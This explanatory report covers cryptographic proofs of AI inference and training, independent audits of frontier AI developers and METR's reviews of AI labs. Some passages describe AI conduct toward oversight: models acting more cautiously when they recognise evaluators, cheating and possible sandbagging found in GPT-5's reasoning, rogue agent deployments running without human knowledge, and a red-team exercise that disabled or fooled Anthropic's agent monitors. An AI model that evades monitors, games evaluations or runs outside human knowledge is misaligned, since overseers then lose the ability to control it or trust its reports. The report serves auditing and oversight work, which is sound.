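A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. Many of these proofs use a method called sumcheck, because most of the work in running a model is computing very long sums. For example, suppose a developer claims that f(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy sums to 9 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

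1. The developer adds the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier tries x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 8 = 9, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Since 7 × 5 + 1 = 36, the developer now has to show that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 36.
3. The developer sends f(5, y), which is 16y + 10. The verifier tries y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 10 + 26 = 36.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3, and gets 16 × 3 + 10 = 58. It calculates f(5, 3) from the original formula and also gets 58, so it accepts.

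A developer that claimed 10 would have to send a false expression in step 1, such as 8x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the true and false expressions almost certainly disagree at a random x. The developer must then defend another false claim, which the last check exposes. Adding four numbers directly would be easier, but checking a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds.

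For an AI model, the formula contains the secret weights, so the verifier can't do the last calculation alone. The developer therefore publishes a commitment to the weights in advance. Like a hash, the commitment prevents the developer from changing the weights later, and it also lets the developer prove the value needed in the last step. The developer disguises its messages with further random numbers so that they reveal nothing about the weights. For steps other than simple sums and products, the proof uses tables of permitted inputs and outputs.

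Checking a proof is usually quick, but producing one takes a lot of computing power. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value, which together take up far more memory than the model.

### How large a model these proofs can handle

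The time needed to prove that a model was run correctly fell quickly in 2026. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's method prepares its evidence in milliseconds but checks only a sample of the computation.

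By November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) could prove a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5, a 32-billion-weight model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself and cost 6.4 cents. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so the method suits models whose weights are already public.

The largest model in these comparisons is Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. Solberg describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that hides the weights and processes about 111 tokens a second for Maverick on one GPU. By default, each proof covers only the model's top choice for the next token after a passage of 1,024 tokens. A looser check can cover every token of a reply, but it can't show whether the system chose randomly among likely words as it should have. The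 invented model has about a trillion weights, two and a half times as many as Maverick.

Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that computes in whole numbers, which behaves slightly differently from the usual version. Solberg found that the two versions of Qwen2.5 ranked the same next token highest 86 per cent of the time. The proof is therefore little evidence about the product unless customers also receive the whole-number version.

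Proving a test like the 300 attempts is becoming practical for a medium-sized model. Sable takes 398 seconds to prove a conversation of 16,384 tokens, so proving 300 conversations of that length would take one GPU about 33 hours. The proof would cover the model's replies, but not the sandbox that ran its code or the person who checked the results.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) address a different weakness: a developer who has already seen a test can train a model to pass it. In their design, the developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the questions, then proves the model's score. From separate measurements of each operation, they estimate that proving the main operations would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text. Although the "PoT" in the name stands for "proof of training", the system proves only the finished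 model's score, not how the developer trained it.

Proving the training itself is much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the previous one. Liang and colleagues report that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Xia and colleagues describe a system for language models that proves a limited form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small added part of the model. Proving one step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving the invented developer's 87-day run would take nearly 240 years on the same amount of hardware.

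### Secret training runs and bad tests

A proof about one training run does not rule out another. The developer could secretly train a second, more dangerous model on other computers, and every check of the declared model would still pass. Finding the secret run would require monitoring the computers themselves, which is the broader proposal in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*.

Nor does proving a score make up for a badly chosen test, such as one with prompts only in English.

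| Method | What it can establish | Model size and cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | The repeated steps roughly match the record | Small image models; the cost of repeating the chosen steps | Forged histories, undeclared runs |
| Proof of training data | The model trained on most of the declared data | 124 million weights; 1.3% of training compute, plus any repeated steps | Small additions, backdoors, undeclared runs |
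| Exact repetition | The repeated steps match perfectly | 1.6 billion weights; training about 5 times slower, plus the cost of repeating steps | Steps nobody repeats, poison in the declared data, undeclared runs |
| Secure hardware | A particular test gave this score on a particular model | 8 billion weights; about 48 times the cost of a GPU in the 2025 prototype | Flaws in the chip, dishonest chip makers, badly chosen tests |
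| Proof of a model's output | A particular model gave this output | 400 billion weights with weights hidden, at about 111 tokens a second; 32 billion without hiding them, at 41 to 50 times the computing time | How the developer trained the model, badly chosen tests |
| Proof of a score | A model fixed in advance got this score on the auditor's questions | 13 billion weights; an estimated 131 seconds for the main operations on 512 tokens | How the developer trained the model, badly chosen tests |
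| Proof of training | Each step followed the declared procedure | Limited fine-tuning of 13 billion weights; about 1,000 times the computing time | Poison in the declared data, undeclared runs |

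## How an independent audit of an AI developer works

Cryptographic proofs can confirm a model's score, but people still have to judge whether the test was good and whether the company acted on the result. Outside auditors can do this if the company gives them enough access. Leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire such auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. But "audit" can mean several kinds of check, and a company that passes one might fail another.

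### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | Question | What a pass does not mean |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | What does this model do under these conditions? | That it behaves the same way with other prompts, tools or users |
| Checking compliance | Did the company follow its own policy, or the law? | That the policy is strict enough |
| Certifying a management system | Does the company have organised routines for managing AI or security? | That any particular model is safe |
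| Auditing the organisation | Are the company's safety claims true, and are its practices good enough overall? | That nobody deceived the auditor, or that nothing is wrong outside the audit's scope |

Suppose the invented developer's final model passes its safety test, the right managers approve its release, and the company holds a certificate for its management of AI. Its engineers built the coding model from this final model, and they use it with fewer restrictions than any customer has. If the release policy covers only products for customers, the company can pass these three checks without anyone testing the coding model. An auditor of the whole organisation would ask for a list of every model in use.

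According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 cover both compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it.

### The audit from start to finish

An audit starts with a contract that sets its scope (the systems, risks and period it covers) and its criteria (the standards the auditor will apply). Criteria can come from laws, industry standards or the company's own promises. For the invented developer, one criterion might be that fewer than 2 per cent of attempts succeed, under scoring rules fixed before the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to be able to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers can mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs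 a firm that sells such assessments, but the concern is sound, and the report should therefore list what the auditor did not examine.

The auditor and the company then agree on access to staff, models, logs, incident reports and records of decisions. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

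Auditors can rarely read every record, so they take samples. A sample is useful only if it comes from a complete list. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) therefore tell auditors to obtain a full inventory of models and compare it with the logs of training jobs and the systems that deploy models. A training job with no matching model in the inventory needs an explanation.

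Suppose the invented developer's log lists 400 copies of model files, 8 of which nobody approved. An auditor who checks 60 copies at random has about a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 8. If only one copy lacks approval, the chance of finding it falls to 15 per cent. Auditors should therefore check all the riskiest records, such as copies to laptops, and a random sample of the rest.

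Interviews can reveal how staff make decisions in practice. The auditor might interview members of the safety team separately and ask who proposed discarding the 40 attempts and whether that person had already seen the scores. If their answers differ, the auditor can look for messages from the day of the decision.

The auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests and adds others that the developer has not seen. The model's answers may depend on who it takes the auditor to be. Krywko describes research by the non-profit lab Transluce, which found that models gave more cautious answers to people they took for AI company employees, although the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not suspect that anyone is watching.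 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use does not help people anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need to sample ordinary use and also test for new problems.

The auditor then drafts a report of its conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, but it should not be able to veto a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the final record to include the company's objections and the auditor's answers. They also want an arbitrator to settle disputes that would otherwise delay the audit.

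The company's board and senior executives receive the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public might get only a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. According to Cooley (2026), the Illinois law requires a developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit.

Redaction is already contentious. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators about as much access as the company's own risk teams have and letting them publish their findings. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that decisions about what to remove would be political and commercial, not technical. An auditor's statement that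 the summary is fair offers some protection, provided the auditor is free to withhold that statement.

Finally, the auditor checks whether the company has fixed the problems. The Cloud Security Alliance advises auditors to link each planned correction to a finding and to confirm that someone has retested any model the company changed. Audit conclusions also go out of date. If the invented developer later gives its model a web browser, a conclusion reached before that change may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and automatically monitoring settings that change often.

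### Tracing one claim through the records

The hypothetical developer tells customers that "the released model is the one that passed the safety test". An auditor would have to check that the released model is the one that was tested and that it passed.

| Question | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What did training produce? | Build record, 28 April | Four files with hashes beginning 7d10, 9c41, b2e8 and 05fa |
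| What does the safety team say it tested? | Evaluation record, 14 and 15 May | The same four hashes |
| What did the test server load? | The server's own log entries, checked against a root hash the auditor received on 15 May | The same four hashes |
| What did customers receive? | Signed manifest, and files the auditor downloads as a customer | The same four hashes |
| Did the model pass? | Scoring rules, all 300 transcripts and the 2 per cent limit | Not under the original rules |

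The third row matters because the safety team wrote the evaluation record itself and could have entered the wrong hashes. The test server computed its own hashes when it loaded the files, and the auditor's root hash confirms that nobody has changed the server's entries since 15 May.

While tracing the files, the auditor also finds from entry 5 in the activity log that an agent sent file 2 to laptop 17 instead of the test server. A later entry shows a correct copy, and the hash on the test server matches, so the mistake did not affect the test. But a quarter of the weights may still be on the laptop, which is a separate security finding.

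The auditor then reads the transcripts of the 40 discarded attempts and restores the six successes to the results. The success rate is 3.4 per cent if the other 34 attempts remain excluded and 3 per cent if they are included. Both rates are over the limit. The auditor reports that the developer released the model it tested, but that the model did not pass.

The developer might reply that its output filter blocks most malicious code in the finished product. The auditor would include this reply in the report, but the 2 per cent limit applied to the model without the filter. The developer could then repeat the test under rules it has sent to the auditor in advance.

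Customers who use the model over the internet have no files to hash, so the auditor would have to inspect the machines that run the model or statistically compare its answers with those of the tested version. The auditor would also have to compare the settings, because the same weights can behave differently with a new filter or tool.

### AVERI's case for auditing whole companies

The most detailed proposal for such audits is a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Brundage, the lead author, is a former OpenAI policy researcher who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). According to Fortune (2026), he started it on the principle that AI companies should not evaluate their own work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a non-profit think tank trying to make outside audits effective and universal.

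The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by outsiders who verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. These auditors must have deep, secure access to non-public information, so even skilled testing of a public chatbot is not an audit. The paper says that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist, but it also counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at its lowest level. The full definition is therefore better read as a goal than as a minimum requirement.

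Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They argue that auditing one model can give a misleading picture of all four, for several reasons:

- The company may have riskier models that the auditor never sees, like the invented coding model.
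- It may change a model's filters, tools or instructions after the audit.
- Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat might still carry it out as a series of small steps when it works as an agent.
- It may protect its public service well but store the weights badly, so that a thief could bypass the safeguards the auditor tested.

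Auditors should examine the company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of computing use can point to training runs the company has not mentioned. Interviews and records of decisions help auditors judge how much to trust the company's documents.

The example of the coding model shows why this case is convincing. But an audit of a whole company requires many kinds of expertise. Chiodo argues that every role on the development team needs a counterpart on the audit team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit.

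### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. A higher level does not mean that the company is safer, because an auditor could conclude with high confidence that its safeguards are poor.

| Level and confidence | Duration | Access | What it can detect | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with some safeguards off; selected documents and staff | Obvious dangerous abilities and glaring gaps in safeguards | Hidden systems, any deliberate concealment |
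| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the models' internals; samples of logs, computing records, safety cases, staff in several departments | Negligence, selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
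| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident logs everywhere, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

At AAL-1, an auditor might accept the fictional developer's statement that 40 attempts failed for technical reasons. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and look for selective reporting, so it would probably find the six missing successes. It could still miss a second model that the developer trained in secret. AAL-3 is designed to find a secret training run of that size.

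Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. One possible definition they suggest for the most advanced companies is those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best available. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. These sums are small for a frontier developer, so the shortage of experts and the risk of leaks are probably bigger obstacles than the price.

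AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet practical, partly because the auditor has to establish that nothing important is missing. One method is to account for all the company's computing. Suppose the invented developer had 2,000 chips for the 87 days of its training run, or about 4.2 million chip-hours, and its declared work and downtime explain all but 100,000. The unexplained 2 per cent or so is too little to train a second model of the same size, but it could be enough to fine-tune a dangerous version of the first. The calculation also does not cover chips the company has hidden, or someone carrying the weights out on a USB stick.

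The auditor would also have to notice important changes almost immediately, without seeing more secret information than necessary. A data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, could help. It could send auditors a small, agreed stream of information from a data centre without letting them send commands back.

At these levels, auditors must also be able to catch a company that is trying to fool them. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if major investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic because AAL-3 would rely partly on evidence such as proofs of training, which are still far too slow for a frontier training run.

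### Internal audit and security certificates

A company can also audit itself. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that internal auditors report directly to the board and are supposed to have unrestricted access to information, so they can work more continuously than most outsiders. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, of the systems around them (such as logging and access controls) and of governance. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest as people find new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance stay valid for longest.

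They see advantages in a team that combines an in-house chief audit executive with outside specialists. Employees could handle the most sensitive material, and the outsiders would add expertise and credibility. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to reassure the public on its own. In the invented case, an internal auditor might well have found the six discarded successes before the release, but customers would have had to take the company's word for it.

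Outside bodies issue certificates, but these cover narrower questions. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Certifiers check, among other things, how a company handles AI risks, assigns responsibilities and keeps evidence, but a certificate does not make the company's use of AI risk-free (ISO Quality Services, 2026). The standard is mainly about a company's practices, not individual AI systems, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*. The company also defines which systems are in scope, so customers should check whether the certificate covers the product they use. BSI, the British standards body, says the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. A companion standard covers the competence and consistency of certifiers, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*.

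SOC 2 is an American format for reports on a company's controls, such as those for security. As Cybernion explains, the auditor checks the controls against the company's own commitments and does not certify a management system. A company that promises little can therefore get a good report more easily than one that promises a lot. KPMG expects an upcoming update of the SOC 2 criteria to cover AI.

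Newer schemes add technical tests. KPMG (2026) reports that AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, involved more than 900 tests of one of KPMG's products, including attempts to trick it with hidden instructions. Desai describes a new service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2 and repeats the technical tests every quarter. These tests give buyers better evidence about a product, but they do not show how the developer of the underlying model trained it or protects its weights.

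The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines let auditors start from existing SOC 2 and ISO reports, but auditors must check that those reports covered the training systems and data pipelines. They should also confirm that the developer signs its weights and checkpoints and verifies them before deployment. But many of the steps only establish that a policy or test exists, so the auditor has to judge whether it is good enough.

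### Keeping secrets safe from auditors

Developers can reasonably object that every auditor is another person a thief could bribe or hack. The reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026 began with a contractor's access. An auditor who works for rival companies could also carry secrets between them.

Auditors can do much of their work without the most dangerous kinds of access. The auditor traced the invented developer's claim using hashes, logs and transcripts, without needing its own copy of the weights. When auditors need more access, Brundage and colleagues suggest that they work at the company's offices or on monitored devices, and that each auditor see only part of the sensitive material. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements to examine each other's secrets.

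This protects the company better than it protects the audit, because the developer may be able to watch tests run on its own machines and train its next model to pass them. Running the tests in a secure enclave could prevent this. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it with software called PySyft, but only on small systems not in commercial use. For now, the security objection is a good reason to limit full access to a few vetted people, though it is weak grounds for refusing an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit.

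### Auditing before the standards are settled

NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposed the Illinois law, told legislators that frontier safety audits had no recognised standards, established methods or certified auditors. It also argued that auditors could not check compliance with the bill's ban on "unreasonable catastrophic risk" because the bill did not define what was unreasonable, such as whether a 0.1 or 0.01 per cent chance would be acceptable.

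People who favour audits accept much of this. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted criteria are detailed enough. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), about a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says the network of independent evaluators and auditors is only beginning to emerge. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, supports the Illinois law but says audit methods need strengthening. It suggests that the state publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

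The objection is much stronger for some questions than for others. An auditor needs no new standard to compare four hashes, count discarded attempts or check whether a company followed its own release policy. Judging whether a 2 per cent success rate is low enough is harder, because it depends on how much harm the malicious software could do and how much risk the public should accept. The auditor can report that the developer exceeded its own limit and state separately that no agreed standard exists for judging whether the limit was right. But as long as companies write most of the criteria, a company with vague promises will pass more easily than one with precise promises.

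## What audits have found and whether auditors are independent

Outsiders have reviewed several frontier developers since 2025 without agreed standards, and some reviewers saw confidential material. The best-documented reviews are by METR, which also took part in the Hugging Face investigation. METR has found weaknesses in companies' safety arguments, but the companies invite it, decide what it may see, and usually keep some control over what it publishes.

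### Reviews of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its 2025 release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR left some details of the checklist out of its published report, but Sato, replying for METR, said no redaction affected the conclusions.

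In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR acknowledged that its methods would not yet hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. When METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic revised the report within three weeks, and METR reviewed the new version too.

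METR's most critical review, in May 2026, examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and agreed that the risk was very low only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

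METR also examined four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

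One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. METR (2026) reports that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, so METR thought that current models would find such an attack very hard to carry out. This is reassuring only as long as models write down their plans where a monitor can read them.

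### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

In the most detailed review so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one sooner, everyone has less time to test it.

METR's review of Anthropic took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on computing, staffing, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

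Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
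| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so it understates the total uncertainty. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

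METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, employees' average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, a researcher who prepares an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for the training run.

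### What Anthropic's August report left out

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In its August public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the effect at less than a doubling.

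METR could compare the public wording, "less than two", with the private version, which gave Anthropic's central estimate as just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

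The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a difference of 0.03 is meaningless when reasonable methods give values from 1.1 to 2.9. The public version also omitted the private version's warning, a discrepancy that only someone who had read both could have found. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

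Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read the published evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared in an amended securities filing that it had done so, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It is unclear how much METR's work contributed to that decision.

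### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

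Readers can still see how the benchmark estimate varies with different assumptions, what kinds of evidence METR saw, and which kinds Anthropic withheld. They cannot check how METR reached its overall figure of 2 or AI's 80 per cent share of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be METR's most important finding for policy, but Anthropic withheld the details readers would need to assess it.

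Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A British parliamentary committee later asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information, and called the difficulty of verifying METR's work a "trade-off".

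Anthropic's reason plausibly justifies withholding the evidence from competitors and the public, since a rival could use a good research method after reading a single paragraph about it. But it does not explain why a second evaluator, under the same confidentiality rules as METR, could not review the same evidence and report whether it agreed.

### Who chooses the auditor, pays it and edits the report

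METR needed the company's consent for all these reviews. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, says several companies have voluntarily provided early access to frontier models. The terms of publication have varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of a different section of the August risk report, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether.

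| Review in 2026 | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February to March | Redact its own information, or leave without explanation; no veto over the joint report | METR published; some supporting details came out |
| Misalignment section, October | Veto the review or redact any part | No redactions; minor wording changes |
| Research acceleration, November | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence |

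Companies' right to leave the pilot silently weakens it more than the redactions do. If a fifth company had taken part and left after an embarrassing finding, readers of the report would not know. METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies affected the pilot's design and some of its own judgements. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer rules on disclosure in future assessments.

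Companies can also narrow an audit's scope. Partway through the November assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public has no outside evidence on that question. Follow-up can also be weak. After METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's agent monitoring during a three-week exercise, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this.

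METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, but it used free tokens. Its website lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners that have provided access and tokens. Receiving access and tokens is a weaker conflict of interest than receiving a fee, but METR still needs the companies to invite it back. It acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

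### Critics of embedded auditors, and the replies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team nearly the same access as its employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Just Security, 2026), Evelyn Aswad questions whether this approach will create meaningful oversight.

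Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, fears that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Edwards, the law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in her interview with Krywko. But Chiodo also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, which is hard to reconcile with his concern because spending time with staff creates those friendships. Rotating the evaluators might reduce the problem, but each new team would have to learn the company's systems. Chiodo also considers it a serious mistake for Anthropic to reserve a right to redact from the start.

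METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last argument is the strongest, because METR could do nothing when Anthropic dropped the computing check. METR's criticisms of Anthropic in May and November are evidence that social ties have not silenced it.

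Desai objects to the rules rather than to METR. In the White House accord, companies promised to hire outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. As Desai points out, one developer could hire a rigorous assessor and another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both would keep the promise. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, and other experts to review the quality of their work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the missing definitions are still a problem.

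Anthropic replies that when it cannot publish evidence, evaluators with deep access can still publish reasoned conclusions. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Using several evaluators reduces the influence of any one relationship, though Anthropic still chooses all of them. A large consultancy may also sell services built on the models it evaluates, which is the kind of relationship Desai wants disclosed.

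### A trial with pollution auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors. The state required many industrial plants to have yearly pollution audits, and each plant hired its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year trial with 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made three changes at once:

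- they assigned auditors to plants at random
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool
- they sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements, a procedure called back-checking.

In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest reductions.

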